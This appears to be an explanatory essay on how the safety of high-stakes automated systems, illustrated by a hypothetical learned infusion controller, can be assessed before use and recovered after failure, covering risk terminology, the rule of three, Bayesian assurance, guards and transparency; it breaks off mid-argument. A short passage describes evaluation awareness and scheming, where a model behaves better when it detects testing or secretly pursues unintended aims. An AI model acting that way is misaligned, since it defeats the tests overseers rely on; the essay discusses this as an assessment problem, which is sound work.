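# Assessability and recoverability as tests of safety for high-stakes automated systems

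## What the two tests ask

Assessability and recoverability are two tests of safety for automated systems whose failure can kill, injure or do other grave damage. A hypothetical infusion controller illustrates what they require. The controller is used in intensive care, on patients too ill to maintain their own blood pressure. Around the clock, it repeatedly reads the pressure from a sensor in an artery, computes how fast a pressure-raising drug should flow, and sends that rate to a pump. If the rate is too low, the pressure falls and the brain and kidneys get too little blood, and if it is too high, the pressure rises and the patient may have a stroke. The software learned its dosing from the records of earlier patients, so no engineer wrote the rule it follows. A nurse watches over the patient and can set the pump by hand.

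*Assessability* is how well those responsible for using a system can establish, before and during use, how likely it is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. Before the hospital switches the controller on, for example, its staff want to know how often it will set a dangerous rate and how much damage a dangerous rate will do. *Recoverability* is how well people or protective devices can stop, contain or repair the harm once the system has gone wrong. The staff therefore also want to know whether the nurse can still save the patient once the rate is wrong.

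Assessability and recoverability are matters of degree, and a system can do well on one test and badly on the other. Suppose the hospital has long records and can assess almost exactly how often the illustrative controller overdoses a patient, but every overdose kills before anyone can reach the bed. Or suppose the nurse always has ample time to correct the pump, but the controller is new and nobody knows how often the nurse will have to.

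### From fault to harm

Safety engineers have separate words for the steps between a defective part and an injured patient, and the illustrative controller can go through all of them. Suppose its pressure sensor drifts and starts to read too low. The drift is a *fault*, an abnormal condition inside the system. The software uses the low reading to compute a rate far above what the patient needs. This is a *failure*, because the system no longer does what its users require. The pump now runs too fast into the patient's vein, which is a *hazard*, a state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm. The surroundings matter because the same pump running too fast into a bucket on a test bench endangers nobody. If the patient has a stroke, the stroke is the *harm*. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, explain hazards with a very similar case, a wrong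 dosage rate on a syringe pump, which engineers trace back to basic faults such as a sticking valve.

The standards use these terms in a different order. In Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the failure comes first. It is the event in which an item loses the ability to perform as required, and Electropedia's *fault* (2015) is the inability that remains afterwards. Computer scientists usually put the fault first. In *A Fault-tolerance Linguistic Structure for Distributed Applications* (2016), a fault leads to an error (a wrong internal state) and then to a failure that the user experiences, and one system's failure can be a fault in the next. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, warns that the terms have no consistent meaning across standards and industries. The computing order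 is more useful for the controller because the time available for a rescue starts running when the fault occurs, before anyone at the bedside has noticed a problem.

A system can also be hazardous when nothing in it has failed. Suppose the designers set the illustrative controller to hold a pressure that suits most patients, but this patient has a bleed that calls for a lower one. The rate is then dangerous even though every part works. McDermid and colleagues describe how engineers, above all in the car industry, came to examine the "safety of the intended function" in its own right. For a long time, engineers had looked mainly at failures and assumed that a system working as intended was safe. Khlaaf makes a similar argument against AI developers who equate a system's safety with its meeting their intentions. For the purposes of recovery, then, a system can have "gone wrong" while doing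 exactly what its makers built it to do.

### Risk, and what is left of it

*Risk* is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. This is the definition in *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC for people who draft standards. The EU's AI Act uses nearly the same words (European Commission, *Article 3*). Frequent small dips in pressure and a rare fatal overdose are both risks of the illustrative controller, and a hospital that looked only at frequency, or only at severity, would misjudge one of them.

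ISO/IEC attach a note to the definition that ties the two tests together. The probability of harm, they explain, depends on people's exposure to the hazard, on the occurrence of a hazardous event, and on the possibilities of avoiding or limiting the harm. For a single patient already connected to the controller, the simplest version is a product:

probability of harm = probability of a dangerous rate × probability that, given a dangerous rate, nobody corrects it in time

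The right-hand factor concerns recoverability, so a hospital cannot finish assessing the risk until it has a view on whether the nurse will succeed. (A nurse who arrives late may still make an otherwise fatal overdose survivable, which lowers the severity of the harm rather than its probability.) The note appears, slightly shortened, in ISO/IEC's *Guide to the development and inclusion of aspects of safety* (2019), which covers medical devices, but not in ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the risk management standard for device makers. The omission changes little, because the definition still uses the probability of harm rather than of a fault, and a wrong rate that the nurse corrects in time does no harm.

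*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after protective measures. If engineers give the illustrative controller an alarm and an upper limit on the rate, a few patients will still be harmed, such as those for whom even a rate below the limit is too high. ISO/IEC accept that every product keeps some residual risk. They therefore define *safety* as "freedom from unacceptable risk", so the controller is safe when people accept its residual risk, given the value they place on steadier blood pressure. Engineering cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. ISO/IEC tie the level to the current values of society, and ISO requires device makers to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify a level. ISO/IEC also advise the writers of standards to avoid the adjective "safe" where it adds nothing, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because readers are likely to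 take the word as a promise.

### Whose decision, and when

A system is high-stakes if it can do severe harm, even if that harm is unlikely. The stakes depend more on how the system is used than on the system itself. The illustrative controller's software can hurt nobody when it runs on a simulated patient in a training room. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home it may work close to frail people who move unpredictably, while in a factory it mostly endangers maintenance staff, who need above all a way to disable it before they start work. An assessment therefore needs stated *operating conditions*, the range of situations for which engineers designed the system and assessed its risk. For the controller these might be adult patients, one particular drug, a working sensor in the artery and a nurse on the unit. Engineers of automated vehicles call this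 range an operational design domain. Khlaaf proposes defining one for AI systems in general, arguing that a model without a stated range of uses has too many possible risks for anyone to assess.

The *operator* is the person or organisation that decides to use the system, supervises it and can intervene. For the infusion controller, the hospital decides whether to use it and so must assess it, while the nurse supervises it and does most of the recovering. The manufacturer is not an operator in this sense, though it estimates and reduces the device's risks before the hospital sees it. ISO's standard does not cover the decision to use a device in a particular clinical procedure. That decision requires someone to weigh the residual risk against the expected benefit, and sometimes only a doctor who knows the patient can do that. The EU's AI Act uses "operator" more broadly. Its six categories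 of operator, which *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) analyses one by one, include the manufacturer of a product that contains AI.

The tests also differ in when they apply. Assessability concerns the decision whether to switch the controller on, which staff face again whenever they review its use. Recoverability concerns what happens after a fault. Engineers sometimes draw the whole sequence as a bow tie, with causes on the left, a hazardous event at the knot and consequences on the right. Recovery belongs on the right-hand side, but a risk assessment has to cover the entire diagram, so the hospital needs evidence about recovery, from drills for example, before any patient needs rescuing.

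Neither "assessability" nor "recoverability" is a standard term. The closest established term for assessability is *assurance*, the work of building justified confidence that a system is dependable. Several terms are close to recoverability. *Controllability*, in car safety, is the ability of a driver or others on the road to prevent the harm in time. *Resilience* is the capacity of people and organisations to adjust to unexpected events and recover from them. *Human oversight*, the AI Act's term, includes the ability to disregard, override or reverse a system's output and to stop the system in a safe state, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. A *safe state* is a condition in which the system no longer poses a danger, as when a train is at a standstill. The illustrative controller has no obvious safe state, because its patient depends on the drug.

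### A safe system and the safe use of a system

Nothing so far requires the dosing software itself to be safe. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, argue that engineers often confuse making an AI component safe with using it safely. They hold that engineers must know or control a component's inner workings to show that it is safe, because testing from outside cannot give enough confidence. This limits which kinds of AI engineers can use and how freely it can learn, which reduces the performance they wanted from AI. To use a component safely, engineers need only design the rest of the system so that the component's mistakes do no harm.

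Winther and Fredriksen give the example of a car whose cameras and image analysis could support adaptive cruise control, blind-spot warnings, lane assist and collision avoidance. They count only the last two as safety functions, and they think conventional engineering can supply both, with a cable in the road for the car to follow and radar or laser ranging with simple rules for braking. AI can then make the cruise control smoother. If the AI misjudges a gap, the simple system takes over, so the error makes the car unreliable, which is a much smaller problem than making it dangerous. They call the example simplified, and it does leave out the work of laying the cable. They also concede that AI may be the only realistic option for fully autonomous driving.

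The argument carries over to the infusion controller in two versions. In the favourable one the hospital already has a proven *guard*, a simpler, separately verified device or program that blocks or replaces unsafe actions of a more complex system. Engineers who add the learned software then have to show only that nothing they added can interfere with the guard. In the other version no separate guard exists, and an older dosing program has kept patients safe by itself. Engineers can keep that program as a back-up and add a monitor that switches to it when the patient's pressure leaves set bounds. Now they have much more to prove:

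- that the monitor notices the trouble and hands over before the patient is in danger;
- that the older program can steer the patient clear of danger from that point;
- that neither the learned software nor the monitor can cause the older program to fail.

Winther and Fredriksen point out that whether this works depends on how fast the controlled process can change. It also depends on the kind of mistake. A guard that caps the rate stops a gross overdose with almost no information about the patient, but catching a rate that is too low requires information about the patient's needs. They argue from system design, without trials, and deliberately leave out human beings, so their argument doesn't cover the nurse.

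In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2025) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". "Use" includes the people, equipment and pressures around the software, such as a staff shortage that makes a hospital rely on technology. Habli wants the people who bear the risk to have a say in what counts as "unacceptable". Nobody can be certain that a system meets this definition, so engineers have to say how confident they are and why, usually in a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use.

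Habli names two features of current AI that make this hard: opacity, which keeps people from seeing how a model arrives at its output, and under-specificity, the gap between what people want from a system and what its specification states. For example, doctors want the illustrative controller to keep a patient's organs supplied with blood, but engineers can only specify a target pressure. Habli also offers a variant of the definition that replaces "freedom from" with "protection from", which emphasizes the capabilities that keep risk down. Recoverability is close to that variant, while assessability is closer to the demand for justified confidence.

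How a system fares on the two tests depends mostly on four properties. *Transparency* is the availability of usable information about how engineers built a system, how it works, what it is doing and why. *Determinism* means that the same input and internal state always give the same output. Both mainly affect assessability. Recoverability depends more on the time people have to intervene and on their capacity to *override* the system, that is, to reject, replace or stop what it is doing. But all four properties can affect both tests. A screen that shows why the rate went up may help the nurse spot the drifting sensor sooner. If the illustrative controller is deterministic, engineers with a full record of its inputs and internal state can replay a fault and fix it before the next patient. The hospital cannot quantify the risk until it knows how long a patient has and whether the manual control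 works.

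## How far risk can be assessed before use

To decide whether to use the illustrative infusion controller, a hospital needs an assessment it can act on, such as "We are 95% confident that this version, on adult patients with a working arterial sensor, will cause at most one serious injury in 100,000 hours." This statement specifies a limit on harm, a confidence level, a software version and operating conditions. Assessability is how well the hospital can arrive at such a statement from evidence it can realistically obtain. If the evidence can only narrow the rate of serious injuries to between zero and one a week, the controller has low assessability, even if it later performs well.

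Reliability is separate from assessability. An old dosing program that has injured one patient in every 1,000 hours for twenty years is unreliable but easy to assess. A new machine-learned program might never injure anyone, but its buyers would have no way of knowing that. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter on safety assessment, distinguishes the *aleatory* probability of a dangerous failure, which is a property of the system and generally unknown, from the *epistemic* probability, which an assessor can work out from the evidence.

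Confidence is different again, because people can be confident without good evidence. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that time pressure and AI-written documents now allow a developer to produce a safety case without anyone having understood the risk. They want decision makers to state what they understand about a system, and others to test whether they can explain it, predict from it and challenge it. They tried the method on two scenarios, one of them about a fictional robot company that wants an AI agent to write its product code. They have not yet given their tests to any decision maker, so nobody knows how well the tests detect a lack of understanding. The worry also applies to the hospital, where a long file from the manufacturer would not make the controller well assessed.

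### What an assessor has to know

For the controller, an assessor needs to know:

- which hazards it can create, such as a rate that is too high, a rate that is too low or a sudden stop;
- the operating conditions, including the patients, the drug, the sensor and the staffing;
- how often it will create each hazard in those conditions;
- how severe the resulting injuries would be;
- how far evidence from simulations, trials or other hospitals carries over to this one.

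The failure rate gets most of the attention because testers can estimate it, but it covers only the hazards that somebody thought to count. If testers look only for overdoses, they learn nothing about underdoses, even after a million hours without a recorded failure. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe hazard analysis as an inexact science that depends on skill and experience. They add that working out what a system's designers have assumed about its surroundings is often the most error-prone part of the job.

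### The rule of three

Suppose the hospital sets a target of at most one serious injury per 100,000 hours of use. The testers run the controller and count *dangerous faults*, here meaning any event that leaves the pump at a dangerous rate, whatever the cause. To be cautious, they treat each fault as an injury, although in real use a nurse would catch some of them.

Now suppose they see no dangerous fault in *n* hours. If such faults occur at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the probability of a clean record is

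P(no fault in n hours) = e^(−rn)

The higher the rate, the less likely the clean record. The testers can therefore ask which rate would produce a clean record only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn = 2.996, or about 3, and so

r ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, after n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on a constant failure rate is about 3/n. If the rate were any higher, there would have been a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in that time.

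To bring 3/n down to one in 100,000, the testers need about 300,000 fault-free hours. That is 34 years with one bed, or nearly fourteen months with thirty beds running day and night. A shorter trial of 30,000 fault-free hours would take the thirty beds six weeks, but it would show only that the controller has at most one dangerous fault per 10,000 hours, which is ten times the target. The true rate might be far lower, but the testers could not conclude that from this trial.

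A controller that meets the target can also fail the trial. If its true rate is exactly one dangerous fault per 100,000 hours, it has only a 5% chance of running 300,000 hours without one. If it is ten times better than the target, its chance is still only about three in four. A single dangerous fault during the trial raises the requirement to about 474,000 hours, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74. Developers who rely on testing alone therefore need a system much safer than the target to have a good chance of passing.

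### What the calculation assumes

The bound holds only if the failure rate is constant, the test conditions represent real use and the software stays the same.

The rate may change over time, for example if sensors drift more as they age. Testers would then have to estimate a rate for each stage of a sensor's life, with fewer hours of evidence for each.

Representative conditions are harder to secure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a program's reliability is defined only for a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure from one environment to another. Suppose 1% of the controller's patients have an internal bleed that calls for an unusual pressure. If the trial excludes them, it provides no evidence about them. If it includes them in proportion, they account for 3,000 of the 300,000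 hours. The average across all patients can then meet the target while the bound for these fragile patients is only one dangerous fault per 1,000 hours, which is a hundred times too weak.

Software updates also make risk harder to assess. Littlewood and Strigini observe that even in ordinary software, a repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make the program. Engineers can often show that a change to conventional code affects only one part, but they mostly can't do this for learned software. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy wrote for the UK's nuclear regulator, explains that a change to the data, the model or the training process alters the model's behaviour in ways that nobody can feasibly predict, sometimes on inputs unrelated to the change. Even reordering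 the training data can matter. Test results therefore apply only to the version tested.

If the manufacturer retrains the controller every three months, thirty beds will accumulate about 65,700 hours on each version. If no dangerous faults occur in that time, the upper bound on their rate is roughly one per 22,000 hours. The count restarts with each new version, so the hospital would never reach its target by testing. Refusing updates would let it accumulate enough hours, but would also leave every known defect in place.

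In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, one contributor concedes that assumptions of this kind are normally wrong but defends the calculation as a best case. If a safety claim fails even when every test hour counts in full, it certainly fails in reality. This is a good reason to use the rule of three to reject safety claims, and to be much more careful about using it to accept them.

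### When the target is far lower

The controller's target is modest compared with those of aviation. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, call a system *ultrareliable* if it fails less than once in ten million hours. The controller's target falls in their middle band. They consider a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about ten billion hours between failures on average. Observing a single failure would take about 1.1 million years on average with one copy under test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Even then, testing would need to continue for longer, because one failure is a very poor basis for an estimate.

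Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even with one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over thirty years, so the requirement is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) later recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that requirements at this level had prompted their earlier paper.

Testers can also repair each fault as they find it and extrapolate from the improvement, but the returns diminish quickly because the faults that show up often are removed early, leaving the ones that rarely do. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time after the 40th failure was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After the 130th, it was 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in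 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the repair records of six experimental programs to the level of reliability that flight requires. They estimated that finding just the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

They allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly on each one. Testing a system that receives one input a day would take only 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. They doubt that this helps much in practice, because such systems usually take longer to process each input and somebody has to check every answer. Still, engineers could connect the infusion controller to simulated patients whose blood pressure changes a hundred times faster than a real person's, and complete 300,000 simulated hours in about four months. The remaining doubt would be whether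 the simulated patients respond as real ones do, which a longer simulation would not resolve.

Extremely reliable software may still exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Engineers learned this from the long use of many copies and could not have established it beforehand. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that where they can, merely following a standard may cause them to miss chances to reduce the risk. This is compatible with the infeasibility results, which concern the most extreme targets. A hospital, for example, could test a frozen version of the controller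 to its target, given enough time.

Driving deaths occur at an intermediate rate, a little over one per 100 million miles for American drivers. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a calculation by RAND Corporation researchers that automated cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives the same figure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

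Showing that automated cars are better than human drivers takes much more driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) gives RAND's figure for a 20% improvement as 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and the better cars about 44. But chance alone would move the second number up or down by about 7, so the difference of 11 is only just distinguishable from chance. The same paper criticises RAND and two carmaking studies for using the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. It proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes, but this doesn't remove the need for more driving.

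In *Driving to Safety*, the 2016 RAND report behind these figures, Kalra and Paddock estimate that demonstrating the safety of self-driving cars would take hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles of test driving. Even on aggressive assumptions, the fleets of the time would have needed tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive that far. They conclude that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. The public may also expect self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby report wide acceptance of a target 100 or even 1,000 times better. By the rule of three, demonstrating a hundredfold improvement would take 27.5 billion miles without a death.

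### What prior confidence can add

The rule of three assumes no prior knowledge of the system, but engineers usually know quite a lot about it. Bayesian methods let them express their beliefs as probabilities before a test and then update those probabilities with the results.

Littlewood and Strigini start with an observer who has no prior belief at all. After n hours without a failure, this observer should give the following probability to another t hours without one:

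P(no failure in the next t hours) = n / (n + t)

If t equals n, the probability is one half, so after 30,000 clean hours the hospital has an even chance of another 30,000. For a 95% chance, it can look ahead only about 1,580 hours, which thirty beds use up in a little over two days. To do much better, the observer has to start with a strong belief that the system is reliable. In one of the paper's examples, the goal is an even chance of a million hours without failure after a test of only a thousand, and the observer essentially has to believe before the test that the system can meet that goal.

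A manufacturer's good record is weak evidence that its next product will succeed. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for the chance of another success, (n + 1)/(n + 2), gives 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance of failure. The formula also treats each new product as a repeat of the earlier ones, which they consider optimistic.

Later work draws stronger conclusions from the same tests. Bloomfield and Rushby describe *conservative Bayesian inference*, which makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with what the engineers believe. If conventional assurance work has made the engineers 95% confident that a system contains no dangerous faults, n hours without failure allow them to expect about another 10n. Bloomfield and Rushby combine this with *bootstrapping*, in which each period of use supplies the evidence for the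 next. A new aircraft type has to avoid catastrophic failure for about a billion hours over its lifetime, but in the first year only a few aircraft fly, for perhaps 100,000 hours in total. Testing for 10,000 hours without failure supports confidence in that first year, the first year's flying helps to support confidence in the second, and so on.

For the infusion controller, 30,000 hours of testing would then justify expecting 300,000 more. However, most of the support for that conclusion comes from the initial 95% confidence. Anyone who is 95% sure that a program has no dangerous faults is already, before any testing, at least 95% sure that it will never cause a dangerous failure. The engineers' initial confidence comes from a near-complete understanding of how the software works, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that AI components may not qualify for the method because nobody understands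 them in that way. The contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, who reworked the RAND problem with colleagues using Bayesian methods, considers it more realistic to ask how much driving adds to earlier claims, since nobody would develop a vehicle without taking precautions first. That is true, but someone then has to justify the earlier claims, which is the difficult part for learned software.

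### Why learned models are harder to assess

Conventional assurance shows that a program does what its specification requires. Adelard explains that a learned model usually has no complete specification. If engineers could state the correct output for every input, they could probably write an ordinary program instead of using AI. In practice, the training data take the specification's place. For the illustrative controller, these data are the record of what doctors and nurses gave earlier patients, including any mistakes they made.

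Testers of ordinary software can also skip most values in a range if the program behaves correctly at the edges and they understand how it works in between. Adelard reports that learned models have shown defects far from any edge that a tester would think to check. Correct doses at pressures of 62 and 64 therefore don't guarantee a correct dose at 63. Developers commonly set aside part of the data, here the hospital's records, for testing. This shows whether the model fits the records, but it cannot reveal a flaw present in all of them, such as one caused by a sensor that always read slightly high. Some models also produce a confidence value for each output, but Adelard advises against treating these values as probabilities, because there is little evidence that they match how often the output is correct.

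The inputs can also change after the assessment, which engineers call *data drift*. A learned model performs best on cases that were common in its training data, so its failure rate depends on how often each kind of patient appears as well as which kinds are allowed. If the unit starts to admit older patients, the controller may become more dangerous even though every patient is still within the operating conditions. Some models keep learning during use. Adelard considers it infeasible to predict how they will change and would limit them to applications where any future behaviour is tolerable.

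As Khlaaf argued, general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have too many possible risks to assess unless their range of uses is stated. A company that builds a product on such a model depends on what the developer discloses, and Barrett and colleagues report that developers do not currently offer their customers a safety case for the model as a component.

Probabilistic risk assessment came to prominence in the Apollo space programme and is now standard in nuclear power. Engineers trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident, such as damage to a reactor core, and combine the probabilities of the steps. For a power grid, they can use the known failure rates of generators, lines and breakers. A neural network does not divide into parts with their own failure rates, and an AI system may cause harm in ways the analysis left out. In *Adapting Probabilistic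 Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to make risk estimates possible despite these difficulties.

Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors to examine each of a system's capabilities, knowledge and access, trace how it could lead to harm in society, and place likelihood and severity in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide. Assessors record the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate, and a software workbook combines the estimates in a report card. Critics can then see which assumptions to challenge, and the broad bands avoid the false precision of an exact figure without evidence. But a band based on judgement is only as reliable as that judgement, and the procedure has no equivalent of the 95% in the rule of three, which follows from the data and stated assumptions regardless of who does the calculation.

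Finally, a model may behave differently when people test it. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's capacity to detect from its input that it is being tested. Wisakanto and colleagues list reasoning about its own situation among the ways an AI system can change its behaviour, and warn of capabilities that appear only in real use. If a model acts more carefully whenever its input looks like a test, the rule of three limits only its failure rate in tests, however many hours of testing are added. Barrett and colleagues chose an extreme version, *scheming*, for their robot company. A scheming AI agent secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend.

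The illustrative controller has no aims, but it could show a harmless-looking version of the same problem. Adelard describes how a model meant to find abnormalities in X-ray images could instead learn to recognise the name of the hospital that supplied most of the abnormal images. A dosing model trained partly on simulated patients could similarly come to depend on the unnaturally smooth signal of a simulated sensor, and dose well only when it receives such a signal. To guard against this, the hospital could run the controller on real patients while nurses set the doses, with its output going to a log instead of the pump. The controller's inputs would then be genuine, but the patients would be responding to the nurses' doses, so the hospital would still not have seen what happens when the controller must respond to the effects of its own doses.

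### Narrowing the operating conditions

If assessors can't establish that a system is safe in all conditions, they can try to establish that it is safe in a narrower set. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a self-driving car that operates only on motorways or in traffic jams, which are easier than city streets. Similarly, the hospital could exclude patients with an internal bleed from treatment with the infusion controller. The 1% of patients for whom the evidence was weakest would then no longer depend on that evidence, and the trial would better represent the remaining patients.

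The exclusion works only if a person or device detects when a patient no longer qualifies. Adelard calls such a device an *environment monitor*, and warns that many conditions are hard to check automatically. "No internal bleed" is one, since a bleed can start at any time and no sensor on the controller detects it. Researchers are working on software that recognises inputs unlike the training data, but Adelard advises against relying heavily on it, partly because, like the model, it depends on the training data. The hospital may have to choose a stricter condition that is easy to check, such as a stable blood count within the last six hours, and exclude some patients who would have been safe.

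This is the main drawback of the remedy. At the extreme, a hospital could allow only inputs on which the controller has already passed a test, but then the controller couldn't handle new cases, which was the reason for using a learned model. Sometimes engineers can change the surroundings instead. Adelard suggests extra lighting for a camera system that fails in the dark, and Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track. Engineers have fewer such options with infusion patients, although they could add a second pressure sensor.

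### Relying on a guard

Engineers can also rely on a guard, as in Winther and Fredriksen's argument, but then they have to assess the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish guards that need AI from *assured* guards, which use none. For example, suppose an unmanned aircraft is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace, however the AI flies it there. A conventional navigation system can check its position, and a conventional guidance system can take over at the boundary.

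A self-driving car is a harder case because its guard must locate other road users, which usually only AI can do. Bloomfield and Rushby call a guard that depends on AI *unassured*. They cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and so never determined where she was going. A guard that relied on the same software's output would have had the same error. Simple emergency braking needs no AI, but it is crude. In tests by the American Automobile Association, current systems gave some protection against rear-end collisions and none against sideways collisions at junctions.

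Bloomfield and Rushby consider it naive to assume that two AI systems checking each other will fail together only once in 100 million cases if each fails once in 10,000. Some situations are difficult for any system, so both are likely to fail in them. They still see a use for a second AI system as a middle layer, like the limitation system in a nuclear plant. That system sits between the control system for normal running and the shutdown system on which safety finally depends. It steps in when the plant leaves a safe range, which prevents frequent shutdowns, and it can do this without extremely high reliability. Bloomfield and Rushby also propose a set of simple guards for specific situations, such as dense traffic or motorways, with a detector to select the right one. They think engineers could build the detector without AI, or with AI that can credibly be trusted.

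A simple guard can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose engineers add a fixed upper limit on the infusion controller's rate, using a device so simple that they are 95% sure it has no faults. In the worst case, a faulty guard never works. If the 30,000-hour trial's bound of one dangerous fault per 10,000 hours is correct, the expected rate of overdoses that get past the guard is then at most 5% of that, or one per 200,000 hours. The two figures can be multiplied because the 5% is the engineers' probability that the guard has any fault, which does not depend on how difficult a particular patient is.

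For overdoses above the limit, six weeks of testing and a well-understood guard achieve what would otherwise take fourteen months. For rates that are too low and overdoses below the limit, the bound remains one per 10,000 hours. A guard that also measured arterial pressure could catch some of these, but if it used the same drifting sensor as the controller, it would allow the same wrong dose.

Adelard describes a general trade-off in which tighter limits on an AI component's output make it easier to show that the whole system is safe, but reduce how much the component can contribute. If every output within the limits is safe, a random number generator would be safe too, so the manufacturer still has to show that the AI is worth having. Adelard's report also covers *health monitors*, which check the model's internal state for signs of trouble. Most of these are part of the model or depend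 on its outputs, so they are about as hard to assess as the model itself.

A guard must also be able to respond when it detects a problem. The guard on the unmanned aircraft can steer it back into its block of airspace. Because a conventional program can seldom do the job that engineers gave to AI, Adelard expects that control will usually pass to a person, such as the nurse in the intensive care unit.

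## What transparency adds to an assessment

People use the word "transparency" for several kinds of information. One is what the infusion controller has been doing, which a nurse needs to know when taking over from it. Another is which patients its makers tested it on, which the hospital that bought it needed to know before then. Test records are little help in an emergency, and a clear bedside screen is no substitute for tests. People also use the word for insight into a model's internal workings and for explanations of its individual outputs.

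### Four kinds of transparency

*Records* cover how engineers designed a system, which data they trained it on and how it performed in tests. Buyers and regulators use them when deciding whether to allow a system into use, and again whenever it changes. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends a locked version of the model for each clinical release, with a record of the data and software used to produce it. A new threshold, or a change to the code that prepares the data, can alter the output even if the model stays the same. The infusion controller's records might show that hardly any patients in the training data had kidney failure. The hospital would then know that it has almost no evidence about such patients.

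Insight into *internal workings* means knowing how a model turns inputs into outputs in general. Engineers and specialist assessors use it to decide whether the model is likely to behave well in untested cases. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* distinguishes two obstacles to this insight. *Training opacity* means that experts cannot explain how the training data led to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Inference opacity* means that they cannot explain why the model produces a given output from a given input.

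Engineers can reduce inference opacity by experiment. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes how Tomašev and colleagues examined a model that predicted acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. They set the weights of individual variables to zero to see how the predictions changed, and checked whether the model could also predict known biological markers of the condition. Grote considers this a useful check but no guarantee of stable performance, partly because the model used so many variables. A similar check on the infusion controller might reveal a defect that ordinary testing could easily miss, such as an infusion rate that depends on the time of day because nurses in the training records tended to adjust the pumps just before their shift ended.

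An *explanation of a single output* covers one decision, such as why the controller has just doubled the rate. Nurses and doctors use it to decide whether to accept the decision, and investigators use it after an accident. In Grote's toy example, a model predicts that an intensive care patient is at high risk of kidney failure, and the explanation attributes 25% of the prediction to advanced age, 20% to high blood pressure and 15% to high creatinine, a waste product in the blood. For the controller, an explanation might attribute nearly all of the doubling to a falling pressure reading. A nurse who can feel a strong pulse would then suspect a faulty sensor.

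Such explanations usually come from a separate calculation, which may not reflect what the model did. Grote reports that in 2018 Adebayo and colleagues tested *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a model's output. They compared maps for a trained model with maps for an untrained one with random settings, and often found no difference. A map that looks the same for a model that has learned nothing can hardly show what a trained model has learned. A 2021 study found the same problem in models for medical diagnosis.

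A *live display* shows what a system is doing and its level of confidence, which helps the person supervising it decide whether to step in. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of autonomous ships, which operators on shore may have to take over in an emergency. It favours displays that show the risk of collision and the navigation rule the ship is applying, and that adjust how much they explain according to how busy the operator is.

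*Operationalizing trustworthy artificial intelligence in clinical and operational workflows* (Khashu, 2026) proposes giving hospital systems confidence scores, uncertainty estimates and alerts for inputs unlike the training data, so that the systems do not fail silently. Khashu has not tested the proposal, and it might not catch the drifting sensor. A slightly low reading looks ordinary, so the controller's screen could show the wrong pressure with high confidence and no alert. In that case a second sensor would help the nurse more than any further information about the software.

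### Can anyone assess an opaque system?

Some critics of opaque AI think that nobody can properly assess it. Set out in full, their argument runs:

1. Before using a system that can kill, the hospital must establish how likely it is to do so in the hospital's own conditions.
2. Testers can try only a small fraction of the situations that will arise, so the hospital has to extend their results to untested situations.
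3. To extend the results, the hospital must know why the system behaved as it did in the tests.
4. Nobody knows this about an opaque system.

If all of this is true, the hospital cannot responsibly use an opaque controller, however well it does in trials.

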